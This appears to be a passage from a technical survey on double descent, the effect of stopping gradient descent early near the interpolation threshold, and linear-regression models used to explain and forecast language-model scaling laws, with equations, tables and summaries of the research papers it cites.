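The perturbation ε comes from the left-out example, which pulls the two runs apart. It equals the total variance of the gradients across examples divided by n − 1, so it is larger for small training sets. The contraction c reflects the n − 1 examples that the runs share, which draw them together. If ε and c were constant, the gap would approach ε/c. For example, with ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the gap would be 0.063 at time 10 and level off at 0.1. In the experiments, both ε and c shrank during training.

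The solution can be written as r·K_n r, where r is the vector of loss gradients with respect to the network's initial outputs and K_n is an n-by-n matrix that summarizes the whole training run. For squared error, r is proportional to the initial training errors, so the expression has the form of a kernel formula. It closely matched the measured gap for several architectures, datasets and sample sizes, and for linear regression it reproduced the known results exactly below, at and above the interpolation threshold. But K_n depends on the gradients along the actual path of training, so the expression, like regression with a trained network's final kernel, can explain a gap only after training.

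The choice of regression matters most when data are scarce. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows this by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of simple curves. Rescaling the polynomials did not change the fit when there were more samples than polynomials. With fewer samples, the scaling determined which polynomials the regression used first and changed the test error, although a wide range of scalings worked well.

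They write that these regression results carry over almost unchanged to lazy networks, but that practical networks often operate far from that limit.

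## Incomplete training near the interpolation threshold

Without ridge regularisation, the theory predicts a sharp peak in test error at the interpolation threshold, where n = p. Researchers who train by gradient descent often find a much lower peak, or none. Stopping gradient descent before it converges can cause this gap by itself, even if the linear theory is correct. Near the threshold, the closed-form solution has its highest test error and gradient descent takes longest to reach it, so a run of ordinary length stops far short.

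### The slowest mode at the threshold

Under gradient flow, the training error in mode j shrinks as exp(−λ̂_j t), so the error in the slowest mode takes a time of order 1/λ̂_min to decay, where λ̂_min is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K/n.

Take the isotropic case, p independent Gaussian features of variance 1. The earlier result for equal modes applies here as well: for large n and p, the nonzero eigenvalues of K/n range from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². The ratio of the largest to the smallest is

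[(1 + √(p/n)) / (1 − √(p/n))]².

| p/n | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Ratio | Time 1/λ̂_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 34 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | 1,400 | 380 |
| 0.99 | 0.000025 | 3.98 | 158,000 | 40,000 |

Gradient descent with the best fixed step size shrinks the slowest-decaying component of the error by a factor of 2.7 in about κ/2 steps, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. That is about 17 steps at p/n = 0.5 and 79,000 at p/n = 0.99. Swapping p and n leaves κ unchanged, so training is equally slow just above and just below the threshold.

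At n = p, the lower edge of the eigenvalue range is zero. The smallest eigenvalue of an actual training set is still positive, but the largest is typically about 13p² times as big, or 130,000 times for 100 features and 13 million times for 1,000.

ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* gives a geometric reason for the tiny eigenvalue. Each new example overlaps with the directions that earlier examples cover, so less and less of it points in a new direction. With 100 features, an example has an average squared length of 100. The part outside the span of the earlier examples has an average squared length of 51 for the 50th example and 1 for the 100th. The training set therefore barely varies along the last direction. Examples beyond the 100th add variation in every direction, and the smallest eigenvalue rises again.

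### What a finite run leaves undone

For isotropic features and a start from zero, the excess error after training for time t is

Σ_j [ v_j² exp(−2λ̂_j t) + (σ²/(nλ̂_j)) (1 − exp(−λ̂_j t))² ],

where v_j² is the target's weight along direction j. The first term is signal that the regression has not yet learned, and it falls with time. The second is noise that the regression has fitted, and it rises. A direction with λ̂_j = 0 never changes and keeps its whole v_j².

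In an example with n = p = 100 and σ² = 0.25, a total signal of 1 is spread evenly, so each direction has a weight of 0.01. Fully learning a direction with λ̂_j = 0.0001 removes 0.01 of error from unlearned signal but adds 25 from fitted noise. At t = 100, gradient flow has gone only 1% of the way in that direction, and the fitted noise adds 0.0025.

The next table gives the sum over all directions for n = p, in the limit of many features. The fully trained solution has zero training error and infinite excess error.

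| Training time t | Training error | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 0.087 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.0032 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 16 |

Late in training, the excess error grows as √t while the training error falls as 1/√t, so training a hundred times longer multiplies the peak by about ten. The peak is still far from its final height when the training error is 0.01, which is only 4% of the noise variance and could be mistaken for convergence. At n = 2p, training has finished by t = 100, because the slowest error has shrunk by a factor of about 5,000. The same training time can therefore be long enough for most of a learning curve but far too short at its peak.

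*Double Descent Demystified* tested what the peak depends on by removing its causes one at a time. The test used ordinary linear regression on three real datasets (house prices in California, the progression of diabetes, and life expectancy by country) and a synthetic one. In each, the error at a test point x contains the sum

Σ_r (1/s_r)(x·v_r)(u_r·E),

where s_r is the r-th singular value of the training features, v_r and u_r are the matching directions in feature space and across training examples, and E lists the errors that the best possible linear model would make on the training labels. The peak needs all three factors to be large at once.

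- Setting all singular values below a cut-off to zero shrank the peak or removed it.
- Projecting the test points onto the leading directions of the training data did the same.
- Replacing the labels with the predictions of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset, so that E is zero, removed the peak entirely.

Stopping early has nearly the same effect as the cut-off, because gradient descent has hardly moved along the directions with small singular values. The third ablation covers more than random label noise, because E is also nonzero if the true relationship is nonlinear or the data lack a relevant feature. In those cases, the regression has a peak even with noiseless labels.

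*Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) reports that, in regressions with random ReLU features, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue peaked at n = p in every setting, whether or not the test error did. Where that ratio was lower, the optimiser reached a lower training loss and the peak in test error was higher. These models are linear in their trained parameters, so linearisation error cannot explain why test error did not peak in some settings.

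### Exact results for a chosen stopping time

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) derives the error of linear regression as a function of training time. Changing the units in that result gives the sum in the previous subsection. In the paper's simulations with 300 features, averaged over 20 trials, training and test errors matched the predictions at n/p = ½, 1 and 2.

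They also worked out how close early stopping comes to the best ridge penalty. If each mode could stop at its own best time, the unlearned fraction of mode j would be r/(λ̂_j + r), with r = σ²/(n v_j²). Ridge regression leaves the same fraction when δ/n = r. A real run has only one stopping time for all modes, but the test errors of early stopping and the best ridge still differed by less than 3%. The difference was largest near n = p, where the eigenvalues are most spread out. In the example with σ² = 0.25, the best stopping time gives an excess error of 0.40 and the best ridge gives 0.39.

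This near-equivalence requires small initial weights. Gradient descent never changes the weights along directions absent from the training data, so large random starting values there add error that training cannot remove. At n = p, the optimally stopped run also has to end before the influence of the starting weights has decayed along the slow directions.

Advani and colleagues then trained a two-layer ReLU network with a frozen random first layer, which is again a linear regression. They used 300 training examples generated by a network of 30 neurons with noisy outputs, and varied the hidden layer from 1 to 16,326 neurons. Overtraining was worst near 300 neurons. The largest network performed best with optimal stopping, but after very long training the best network had only about 60 neurons.

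On 1,024 MNIST images of sevens and nines, the peak was less pronounced. The researchers attribute this to limits on training time and model size, which is plausible, but they did not run the longer experiment that would confirm it.

*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, by Bodin and Macris, gives a more complete calculation for random features. For a noisy linear target, it expresses training and test error at every moment of gradient flow as integrals over eigenvalue densities. The derivation assumes that certain random quantities approach their averages in large systems, and simulations support the results.

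With equal numbers of features and examples, the test error had a clear peak at t = 10¹⁰. Stopping between t = 1 and t = 10 gave a lower test error than training fully, and near n = p the test error dipped just before the peak formed. With many more features than examples, the test error fell in two steps separated by a very long plateau. The training error had settled after the first step, so stopping when the training loss looks flat would miss the second.

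Unfinished training can also create a peak that the closed-form theory lacks. If there is no label noise and the target is linear in the features, the exact solution has zero excess error for all n ≥ p. Gradient flow at n = p still has an excess error of 0.13 at t = 10 and 0.04 at t = 100 in the isotropic example, because it has not learned the slow modes. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021), Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues bounded the excess error after T steps of size η by a multiple of

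(1 − ηλ̂_min)^(2T) + 1/√n.

Only the first term of the upper bound peaks at the threshold, and it shrinks as training continues. The paper concludes that without label noise the peak comes from optimisation alone. An upper bound does not have to follow the true error, but the paper's simulations with 20 examples and up to 100 features also showed a peak. Label noise adds a term that grows as 1/λ̂_min² and does not shrink with more training steps.

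Stopping early lowers the test-error peak when noise dominates, but raises the error when there is no noise. Whether the linear-regression approximation overestimates or underestimates the test error can therefore help identify the cause of the misfit, but only if the noise level is known.

### The price of a low training loss

These results concern gradient descent. Ghosh and Belkin (2022), in *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss*, asked how low the test error of any linear predictor can be, given its training loss. Suppose the training loss is at most τσ², where τ is below 1, so the model has fitted some of the noise. They proved that the average excess error is then at least

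σ² (n/p)(1 − √τ)².

The bound holds for any training algorithm, even one that knows the true coefficients, and makes almost no assumptions about the features.

The result has a short derivation for isotropic features when p is much larger than n. The vector of training label noise has length about σ√n. To shrink the training residuals to length σ√(τn), the coefficients must move far enough from the true ones to change the training predictions by at least about σ√n(1 − √τ). Every singular value of the n-by-p training feature matrix is about √p, so a coefficient error of length c changes these predictions by at most about c√p. Hence c², which equals the excess error for isotropic features, is at least about σ²(n/p)(1 − √τ)².

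At the threshold itself the bound is loose. For isotropic features and n = p, Ghosh and Belkin found the exact minimum in the limit of large n, which simplifies to

σ² (1 − τ)²/(4τ).

The minimum grows without limit as τ goes to zero. With σ² = 0.25 and the training errors from the earlier table, it is 4.8 at t = 1,000, compared with 5.1 for gradient flow, and 0.34 at t = 10, compared with 0.53. Late in training, gradient flow therefore does almost as well as any method could at the same training loss. The peak comes from fitting noise at n = p and would occur with any algorithm that does so.

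Far from the threshold, the training loss matters much less. To keep the excess error below 1% of σ², a model that fits its training data exactly needs at least 100 features per example, while one that stops at a training loss of 0.25σ² needs at least 25. At n = p, stopping at that loss reduces the minimum excess error from infinity to 0.56σ². Ghosh and Belkin argue that the behaviour at large p matters more in practice, since practitioners usually stop with a training loss well below the test loss but well above zero.

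The trade-off also means that the excess error of a linear model can follow a power law n^(−α) only if p grows at least as fast as n^(1+α) or the training loss approaches the noise level. A kernel with infinitely many features meets the first condition, but a finite network that grows only in proportion to its data does not.

### Two peaks that form at different times

An experimenter may also find a peak somewhere other than where they expected it. In *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli showed that a model with d inputs and p parameters can have one peak at n = d and another at n = p. They found both peaks in random-feature regression and in networks with three layers of weights and 196 inputs, trained for 1,000 epochs on very noisy data (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2).

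The activation function makes the peak at n = d softer than the one at n = p. In a large random-feature model, a function such as tanh acts like a linear function of its input plus independent noise. The linear part gives the feature covariance d large eigenvalues, and the noise gives it p − d small ones. If the network were purely linear, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue would reach zero at n = d. The noise acts like a ridge and keeps that eigenvalue above zero, so the peak is soft. At n = p nothing keeps the smallest eigenvalue above zero, so the peak is sharp.

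The peak at n = d comes only from fitting label noise, and adding a ridge hardly changes it because the nonlinearity has already regularised it. The peak at n = p also depends on the random features, persists without label noise, and shrinks with weight decay or averaging over several networks. It forms much later in training because it comes from the smallest eigenvalues. Bodin and Macris found that the peaks form in the same order in their exact calculation.

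A run of moderate length on noisy data can therefore show a peak at n = d and none at n = p. Anyone who compares this curve with the theory for p features may conclude that the theory puts the peak in the wrong place. On CIFAR-10, several peaks appear below n = d because the images vary by different amounts in different directions, and the later peak lies slightly above n = p.

### The peak in trained networks

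Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the term double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* and tested for the effect in regressions and networks. They solved the regressions directly. On 10,000 MNIST digits with random Fourier features (cosine and sine waves in random directions), the peak in test error was very high, and at 10,000 features the classifier did no better than guessing.

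The network had one hidden layer and trained on 4,000 digits with squared error. With ten outputs, it needs about one parameter for each example and class to fit everything, or 40,000 parameters, which it has at about 50 hidden neurons. The test error peaked near this size. But Belkin and colleagues changed the training recipe at the same point:

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
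| Starting weights | Copied from the next smaller trained network, with random values for the added neurons | All random |
| Step size | Cut by 10% every 500 epochs | Constant |
| End of training | Zero classification error or 6,000 epochs | 6,000 epochs |

They reused weights because small networks are hard to train from random starts, and a larger network could otherwise end with a higher training loss than a smaller one. Reusing weights makes the training loss fall steadily with size, as the theory requires, but it also means that networks on either side of the threshold are trained differently, which may account for part of the peak. When they started every network from random weights, the results varied much more and the training loss no longer fell steadily, but they still judged the double descent clearly visible. In their plots, weight reuse raised the squared test error near the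 threshold from roughly 0.35 to 0.55, and the run without it is the fairer test of whether ordinary training produces a peak.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues treated training time as part of a model's capacity. They defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches almost zero training error (in practice, below 10%), and proposed that unusual behaviour occurs when this number is close to n. The definition fits the regression theory, in which gradient descent fits modes with smaller eigenvalues as training continues.

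The largest experiments in "Deep Double Descent" used ResNet-18s of many widths, trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser. With 15% of the labels replaced by wrong ones, test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit its training set. Adding label noise, adding examples and randomly altering the images each made the data harder to fit and moved the peak to wider networks. Without added label noise, test error on CIFAR-10 only plateaued, though the same architecture had a peak on CIFAR-100.

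The test error of a fixed network could also peak during training. Small networks improved throughout, medium-sized ones improved and then got worse, and large ones improved, got worse and improved again. For translation models of some sizes, enlarging the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences increased the test loss.

Stopping training at the best time removed most of these peaks. The one exception Nakkiran and colleagues found was ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise. The equal-eigenvalue regression has no peak with the best ridge penalty, so this exception is harder to attribute to the same mechanism, although regressions with unequal eigenvalues can behave differently.

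*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the label noise for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and averaged over ten random seeds. It reports no second descent during training at any width when the noise was below 2.5%. With 20% noise, removing all but the 100 largest principal components of the images eliminated the second descent. This agrees with the regression picture, where components with small variance cause the late rise in error.

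*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Networks with a base width of at least 15 showed a second descent during training, but narrower ones did not within 4,000 epochs, and their training loss did not keep falling. Because training ended at 4,000 epochs, 15 is the threshold for that length of run and not necessarily for the architecture.

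Kuzborskij and colleagues measured the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the last hidden layer's features in networks with one or three hidden layers trained on MNIST. It dropped sharply when that layer had as many neurons as there were training examples, and the test error peaked in the same region, at around 1,000 neurons. This supports treating the last layer as a regression near its interpolation threshold, but the regression bound doesn't account for how the features below that layer change during training.

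### Nonlinear models since 2025

According to Huang and Deng's 2026 review, theorists have rigorously characterised the peak for linear regression, random features and kernels, but nonlinear deep networks are more complex. Several recent results narrow this gap, each for a particular kind of network.

*The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) proves that nonlinear multilayer networks with a penalty on the products of weights along their paths have a peak at the interpolation threshold. As the training set grows, the low points on either side of the peak get lower, but the peak does not. The theorem concerns exact minimisers of the penalised loss, so it does not show that gradient descent would reach the peak. Its statement about test error also needs an extra assumption on the target function.

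Training can take a very long time to reach its final solution. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) studies networks of width m whose initial output weights do not grow with m. It proves that overfitting can occur only after a training time that grows without limit as m increases. Over shorter times, training closely follows the equations for infinite width. Researchers who train a very wide network for a fixed time could therefore see good test error and no peak, even if the final solution overfits badly.

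Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, analysed networks whose neurons square their inputs. The width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of examples in proportion to d², so the network still learns features. With label noise, the test error at the end of training peaks at a certain number of examples. They calculated the interpolation threshold in the limit of a small penalty. They have not rigorously proved some simplifying steps, but simulations support the predictions.

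In the same analysis, training loss can also be high because the network is too narrow. Above a certain width, gradient flow reaches the lowest possible penalised loss. A narrower network gets trapped at a higher loss that more training does not reduce, whereas a linear regression cannot get trapped in this way.

Some recent evidence for double descent is weaker than it looks. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that test accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% in a network 93 times larger than needed, and on CIFAR-10 from 27.6% near the threshold to 72.0% in the largest network. These results show improvement past the threshold, but a peak in test error at the threshold would also require smaller networks to do better. The 27.6% accuracy could equally come from a small network that trained poorly.

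*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) takes the opposite view of the peak's importance. It argues that early stopping and similar regularisation remove the peak, which may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not report one. The explanation is reasonable, but those studies did not set out to test it, and they could also have missed a narrow peak if the model sizes they tested were too far apart.

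### Separating slow training from a failure of the linear theory

Three checks help to identify the cause when a measured peak is lower than predicted.

If the optimiser is the cause, training longer should keep moving the training and test errors towards the prediction. In the isotropic example with noise, four times as much training halves the training error and doubles the excess test error, so the change is visible well before convergence. Reaching convergence takes much more training, since the slowest mode needs about 4,700 times as many steps at p/n = 0.99 as at 0.5. If the training loss stays flat far above the predicted minimum, the network may be trapped, as in the quadratic networks or in Boursier and Flammarion's two-layer ReLU networks. Longer training also gives the network's kernel more time to change, so a change in test error alone does not prove that slow modes are responsible.

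Solving the linearised regression by matrix algebra gives E_reg, and training the linearised network for the same T steps as the real one gives E_reg(T). Together they separate the optimisation error from the linearisation error. The direct solution has numerical problems at the threshold. Single precision resolves about one part in 17 million, which is close to the typical eigenvalue ratio of 13 million for 1,000 features and 1,000 examples. Larger problems therefore need double precision. Belkin and colleagues added a ridge of 0.000004 to one of their regressions to keep it stable near the threshold, but even a ridge this small lowers the peak somewhat.

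The simplest way to include the stopping time in the formula is the earlier substitution δ = n/t. For the isotropic example at t = 1,000, this predicts an excess error of 3.8, compared with 5.1 from the exact calculation and infinity from the fully trained formula. The substitution gives the right growth with √t but is about a quarter too low at the peak.

Choosing δ so that the predicted training error equals the measured one works better. At t = 1,000 it gives 4.8, and at t = 100 it gives 1.50 against an exact value of 1.57. It also avoids converting steps of Adam or momentum into a time t, although those optimisers may learn the modes in different proportions than gradient flow does. If a directly solved ridge regression agrees with the formula but the network's test error still differs from the prediction at the matched training error, slow training doesn't fully explain the difference,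 and the linearisation is the more likely cause.

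## Regression models fitted to the loss of language models

Developers of large language models train many small models to forecast the loss of a large one. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is the average cross-entropy of those predictions. The best-known forecasting formula comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which introduced the language model Chinchilla:

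L(p, n) = E₀ + c₁/p^u + c₂/n^w.

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training tokens, and E₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. Developers fit the five constants to measured losses, then choose the p and n with the lowest predicted loss for a given amount of computation, about 6pn floating-point operations.

A linear regression can have a loss of this form if its eigenvalues fall as i^(−a) and its target weights as i^(−b). Researchers choose a and b to fit the losses, without computing any language model's kernel. A network whose kernel changes throughout training could have the same loss curve, so a good fit does not show that the network stays close to its linearisation.

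The constants are also loosely determined. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, quote two estimates of the Chinchilla exponents: u = 0.34 and w = 0.28 from Hoffmann and colleagues, and u = 0.35 and w = 0.37 from a 2024 replication by Besiroglu and colleagues. In the regression model, u divided by w equals a, so the original estimate implies eigenvalues that fall as i^(−1.2), and the replication implies i^(−0.95).

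Predicting the loss of training runs much larger than those used to fit the formula is a harder test, and a formula that predicts it accurately is useful regardless of what happens inside the network.

### A regression that sees only part of the data

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) gives the regression a model size by adding a random projection. Each input has M hidden coordinates, whose variances, the eigenvalues λ_i, fall as i^(−a). The label is a random linear function of all M coordinates. The model fits a ridge regression to p random linear combinations of the coordinates, with p smaller than M. These combinations stand in for the p parameter derivatives of a linearised network, which capture only part of what an infinitely wide network could represent.

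Maloney and colleagues based the power law on measurements of CIFAR-10 pixels and embedded Wikipedia text, whose spectra both roughly followed a power law from about the tenth eigenvalue onwards. A random linear map to more features added only zero eigenvalues to the image spectrum, but a random layer of ReLU neurons extended the power law up to about the smaller of p and n.

They solved the regression exactly for large n and p. Let s be the smaller of n and p, and ℓ the larger. With no ridge and no label noise, the test loss is proportional to

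sκ/(1 − s/ℓ),

where κ solves the earlier κ equation with s in place of n. The result is symmetric, so 1,000 parameters and 100,000 examples give the same loss as 100,000 parameters and 1,000 examples. Since κ falls as s^(−a), the loss falls as s^(−(a−1)) when s is much smaller than ℓ, and it has the familiar peak at n = p.

With the best ridge the peak disappears, and the simulated losses closely followed

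L₀ (1/n + 1/p)^(a−1),

where L₀ is a constant. If a = 1.5, a model with p = n has 1.41 times the loss of an infinitely large model trained on the same data. Doubling p lowers the ratio to 1.22, and further growth brings less and less. The best plan is to increase p and n in proportion, as the Chinchilla study also found for language models.

When p or n approaches M, the loss falls faster than a power law because the model has few hidden coordinates left to learn. Maloney and colleagues propose fitting M to the losses of future language models.

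Their model cannot learn features but still produces power-law losses, so they conclude that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. The result does not show that a language model's exponents are the ones its initial kernel would give. In their simulations, the label depends equally on every hidden coordinate, which forces b = a, and they solve the regression exactly, so training time plays no role.

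### Adding training time

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained the projected regression by gradient flow and let a and b differ. Mode i takes a time of about i^a to learn, so after time t the regression has learned about t^(1/a) modes. The unlearned modes then determine the loss, whichever resource runs out:

| Limiting resource | Modes learned | Loss above its floor |
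|---|---|---|
| Parameters p | about p | p^(−(b−1)) |
| Examples n | about n | n^(−(b−1)) |
| Training time t | about t^(1/a) | t^(−(b−1)/a) |

The first two rows assume that b is below 2a + 1. Language models usually see each token once or a few times, so n grows in proportion to t. If a is above 1, the run reaches the time limit before the data limit. The Chinchilla exponent w therefore corresponds to (b−1)/a, whereas a fully trained regression would give b − 1.

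Computation is proportional to p × t, and it is best divided so that neither the number of parameters nor the number of steps is the only limit on the loss. This requires p to grow as t^(1/a). With a = 2, a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation should have 10 times as many parameters and train for 100 times as many steps. Training one larger model is a better use of the same computation than averaging several small ones, because averaging removes the variation between random starts but does not recover the modes that each model missed.

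The researchers tested the time and model-size predictions on wide residual networks that classified CIFAR-5m images as animate or inanimate. The starting kernel had a = 2.0 and b = 1.15, so the loss should fall as the −0.05 power of computation, which means that halving it takes about a million times as much computation. The linearised networks followed this prediction closely. The ordinary networks learned features and improved substantially faster.

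This test is stronger evidence than a fit because it used a kernel computed from the network. It supports the projected regression as a description of linearised networks, but it shows that the description fails for the networks people train in practice.

### Noise from stochastic gradient descent

Statistical theory normally adds a variance term to the loss, which grows with the number of parameters, but the Chinchilla formula has no such term. Lin and colleagues asked why. They analysed a projected regression trained by stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, one pass over the data and a step size that halves at regular intervals. They split the loss into four parts:

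- the irreducible error, which is the label noise σ²;
- the approximation error from having only p parameters, which falls as p^(−(a−1));
- the bias, from modes that the optimiser has not finished learning, which falls as (nη)^(−(a−1)/a) up to logarithmic factors, where η is the initial step size;
- the variance, from noise in the individual examples, which is roughly the number of learned modes divided by n.

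In one pass over the data, the model learns only about (nη)^(1/a) modes, or p if p is smaller, so the variance stays below the other errors. When the bias dominates, the variance is about η times the bias and falls at the same rate, so it changes the power law's constant but not its exponent.

To check this, Lin and colleagues simulated the regression with a step size of 0.1 and fitted the losses with the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. Like Maloney and colleagues, they assumed b = a. For a = 1.5, the fitted exponents were 0.54 for parameters and 0.34 for data, compared with predicted values of 0.50 and 0.33. For a = 2, they were 1.07 and 0.49, compared with predicted values of 1.00 and 0.50.

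If this explanation is right, variance should reappear when a model reuses its data. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models trained for up to seven passes over their data no longer followed the simple formula. Other work has since extended the regression, including *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) and *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026), which covers an optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradients.

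Noise matters more when the step size is constant. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives four terms in the loss for that case. Two are the time and parameter terms of the Chinchilla formula. The others are the optimiser's noise and a term that depends on both p and t, which arises because the random projection spreads parts of the easy modes over many slow ones.

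If a is above 1, the two Chinchilla terms suffice only when b is below a + 1. The true coefficient vector then has infinite length, which Wei and colleagues argued is the case for real images. For easier targets, where b is larger, the other two terms change the exponents of the best achievable loss.

Paquette and colleagues also found that over a large range of a and b, the best number of parameters grows as the square root of computation. We can therefore infer little about a language model's spectrum from the fact that it follows this rule. They also caution anyone who fits exponents to measured losses that, in their own regression, the measured exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach with a day of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

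### Exponents for networks that learn features

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) returned to the problem in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, using a model that trains the projection along with the regression weights, so its features can change. The new features are still combinations of the original p, so training can strengthen some features relative to others but cannot create one that is not such a combination.

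The effect of feature learning depends on β = (b−1)/a, the exponent of loss against time when the features are fixed. If β is above 1, the coefficient vector has finite length, and feature learning lowers the loss by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. If β is below 1, the weights have to keep growing as the model learns finer modes. This enlarges the kernel, which speeds up the remaining learning.

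A short calculation gives the new exponent, χ. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the analysis shows that the kernel grows as t^(1−χ). Training for time t then has the same effect as training a fixed kernel for about t^(2−χ), which gives a loss of t^(−β(2−χ)). The two expressions for the loss must agree, so χ = β(2−χ), or

χ = 2β/(1+β).

For very hard targets, where β is close to zero, this exponent is nearly twice the fixed-kernel one. The parameter exponent stays at b − 1 because the model still has only the original p features.

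With a = 2 and b = 1.15, the values from the CIFAR-5m test, β is 0.075. The time exponent rises to 0.14 and the computation exponent from 0.05 to 0.072, so halving the loss takes about 15,000 times as much computation instead of a million times.

The researchers compared the prediction with nonlinear networks. Four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle matched χ closely, both for hard targets and for easy ones, for which the theory predicts no gain. Convolutional networks matched it on a million synthetic MNIST digits. On CIFAR-5m, residual networks followed the predicted slope at first but later improved faster than predicted, especially in the settings with the most feature learning. This is probably because real networks build features outside the span of their initial ones. These results are all for squared error and plain stochastic gradient descent, while most language models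 train with cross-entropy and adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

The calculation also shows how a fitted regression can give the wrong kernel spectrum. A feature-learning network with a = 2 and b = 1.15 has a time exponent of 0.14. A regression with fixed features and the same b reproduces that exponent if its eigenvalues fall as i^(−1.08). This regression could match the network's losses at every size and training time, even though the network's initial kernel has a different spectrum.

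### The Noisy Quadratic System

In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fit the loss of language models with a formula intended to also predict the effect of the batch size B, the number of text sequences in each training step. The Chinchilla formula cannot distinguish a few steps on large batches from many steps on small ones.

Their Noisy Quadratic System simplifies the projected regression. A model with p parameters learns the first p modes exactly as they are, with no random mixing, and the remaining modes stay at their starting values. Gradient noise has its own power law over the modes, and its variance is inversely proportional to B. After T steps, the predicted loss is

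L(p, B, T) = E₀
 + Σ_{i>p} W i^(−b)
 + Σ_{i≤p} W i^(−b) (1 − Q i^(−a))^(2T)
 + (1/B) Σ_{i≤p} Σ_{t≤T} Q R i^(−a−r) (1 − Q i^(−a))^(2(T−t)).

The four lines are the irreducible error, the approximation error, the bias and the variance. The seven constants are E₀, the scale W and exponent b of the target weights, the scale Q and exponent a of the eigenvalues, and the scale R and exponent r of the noise. Q already includes the learning rate.

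The bias term follows the earlier rule for gradient descent, with Q i^(−a) in place of ηλ_i. For example, with Q = 0.5 and a = 1, the squared error halves in about 69 steps in mode 100 and about 6,900 steps in mode 10,000. In the variance term, each step adds new noise and shrinks the noise from earlier steps. The noise in a mode trained for long enough settles at about R/(2B i^r), so doubling the batch size halves it.

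Li and Maddison evaluate these sums numerically, replacing long stretches of terms with integrals, whereas the theoretical papers simplify the sums into a few power laws. This captures whichever terms matter at a given size without a separate formula for each regime. One evaluation takes less than a second, and a full fit takes less than five minutes.

### Forecasting runs a thousand times larger

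For the main test, Li and Maddison trained models of up to 2 billion parameters, patterned on Pythia, a public family of language models. They used Adam and trained on web text in sequences of 128 tokens, with a vocabulary of 3,000. They tested nine levels of computation, from 9 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations, each four times the one below.

Li and Maddison fitted both formulas to the lowest four levels. They also fitted the Noisy Quadratic System to runs with varied batch sizes at 10 million and 100 million parameters, but left these runs out of the Chinchilla fit because including them made its forecasts worse.

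They scored each formula by the Huber loss between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. The Huber loss squares small errors but counts large ones in proportion to their size. With the threshold they set between small and large errors, a score of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to an average error of about 1% of the loss.

| Runs | Chinchilla formula | Noisy Quadratic System |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-style, used in the fit | 0.8 | 2.8 |
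| Pythia-style, held out, up to 1,024 times the computation | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-style, held out, varied batch sizes | 9.8 | 5.6 |
| Llama-style, used in the fit | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-style, held out, up to 6 times the computation | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Llama-style, held out, varied batch sizes | 8.7 | 8.2 |

On the largest Pythia-style runs, the average error was about 9% for the Chinchilla formula and 2.5% for the Noisy Quadratic System. The Chinchilla formula matched the runs it was fitted to more closely, but its forecasts were less accurate. The extra constants in the Noisy Quadratic System did not cause overfitting, since its error was about the same on the held-out runs as on the fitted ones.

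Some predictions were further off than the average errors suggest. Measured with squared errors, which give more weight to the worst predictions, the typical error of the Noisy Quadratic System on the same runs was 4.7%, compared with 9.5% for the Chinchilla formula.

The second dataset used models patterned on Meta's Llama, with up to 500 million parameters, trained on the One Billion Word benchmark. The advantage was much smaller there, 2.9 against 3.7. The benchmark has too few tokens to extrapolate more than sixfold, and the Chinchilla formula still works well at that distance. On the Pythia-style runs, Li and Maddison gradually removed the largest runs from the fit. The Chinchilla formula stayed accurate up to about 20 times the fitted computation, and the Noisy Quadratic System up to about 4,000 times. Beyond that point, only two levels remained to fit.

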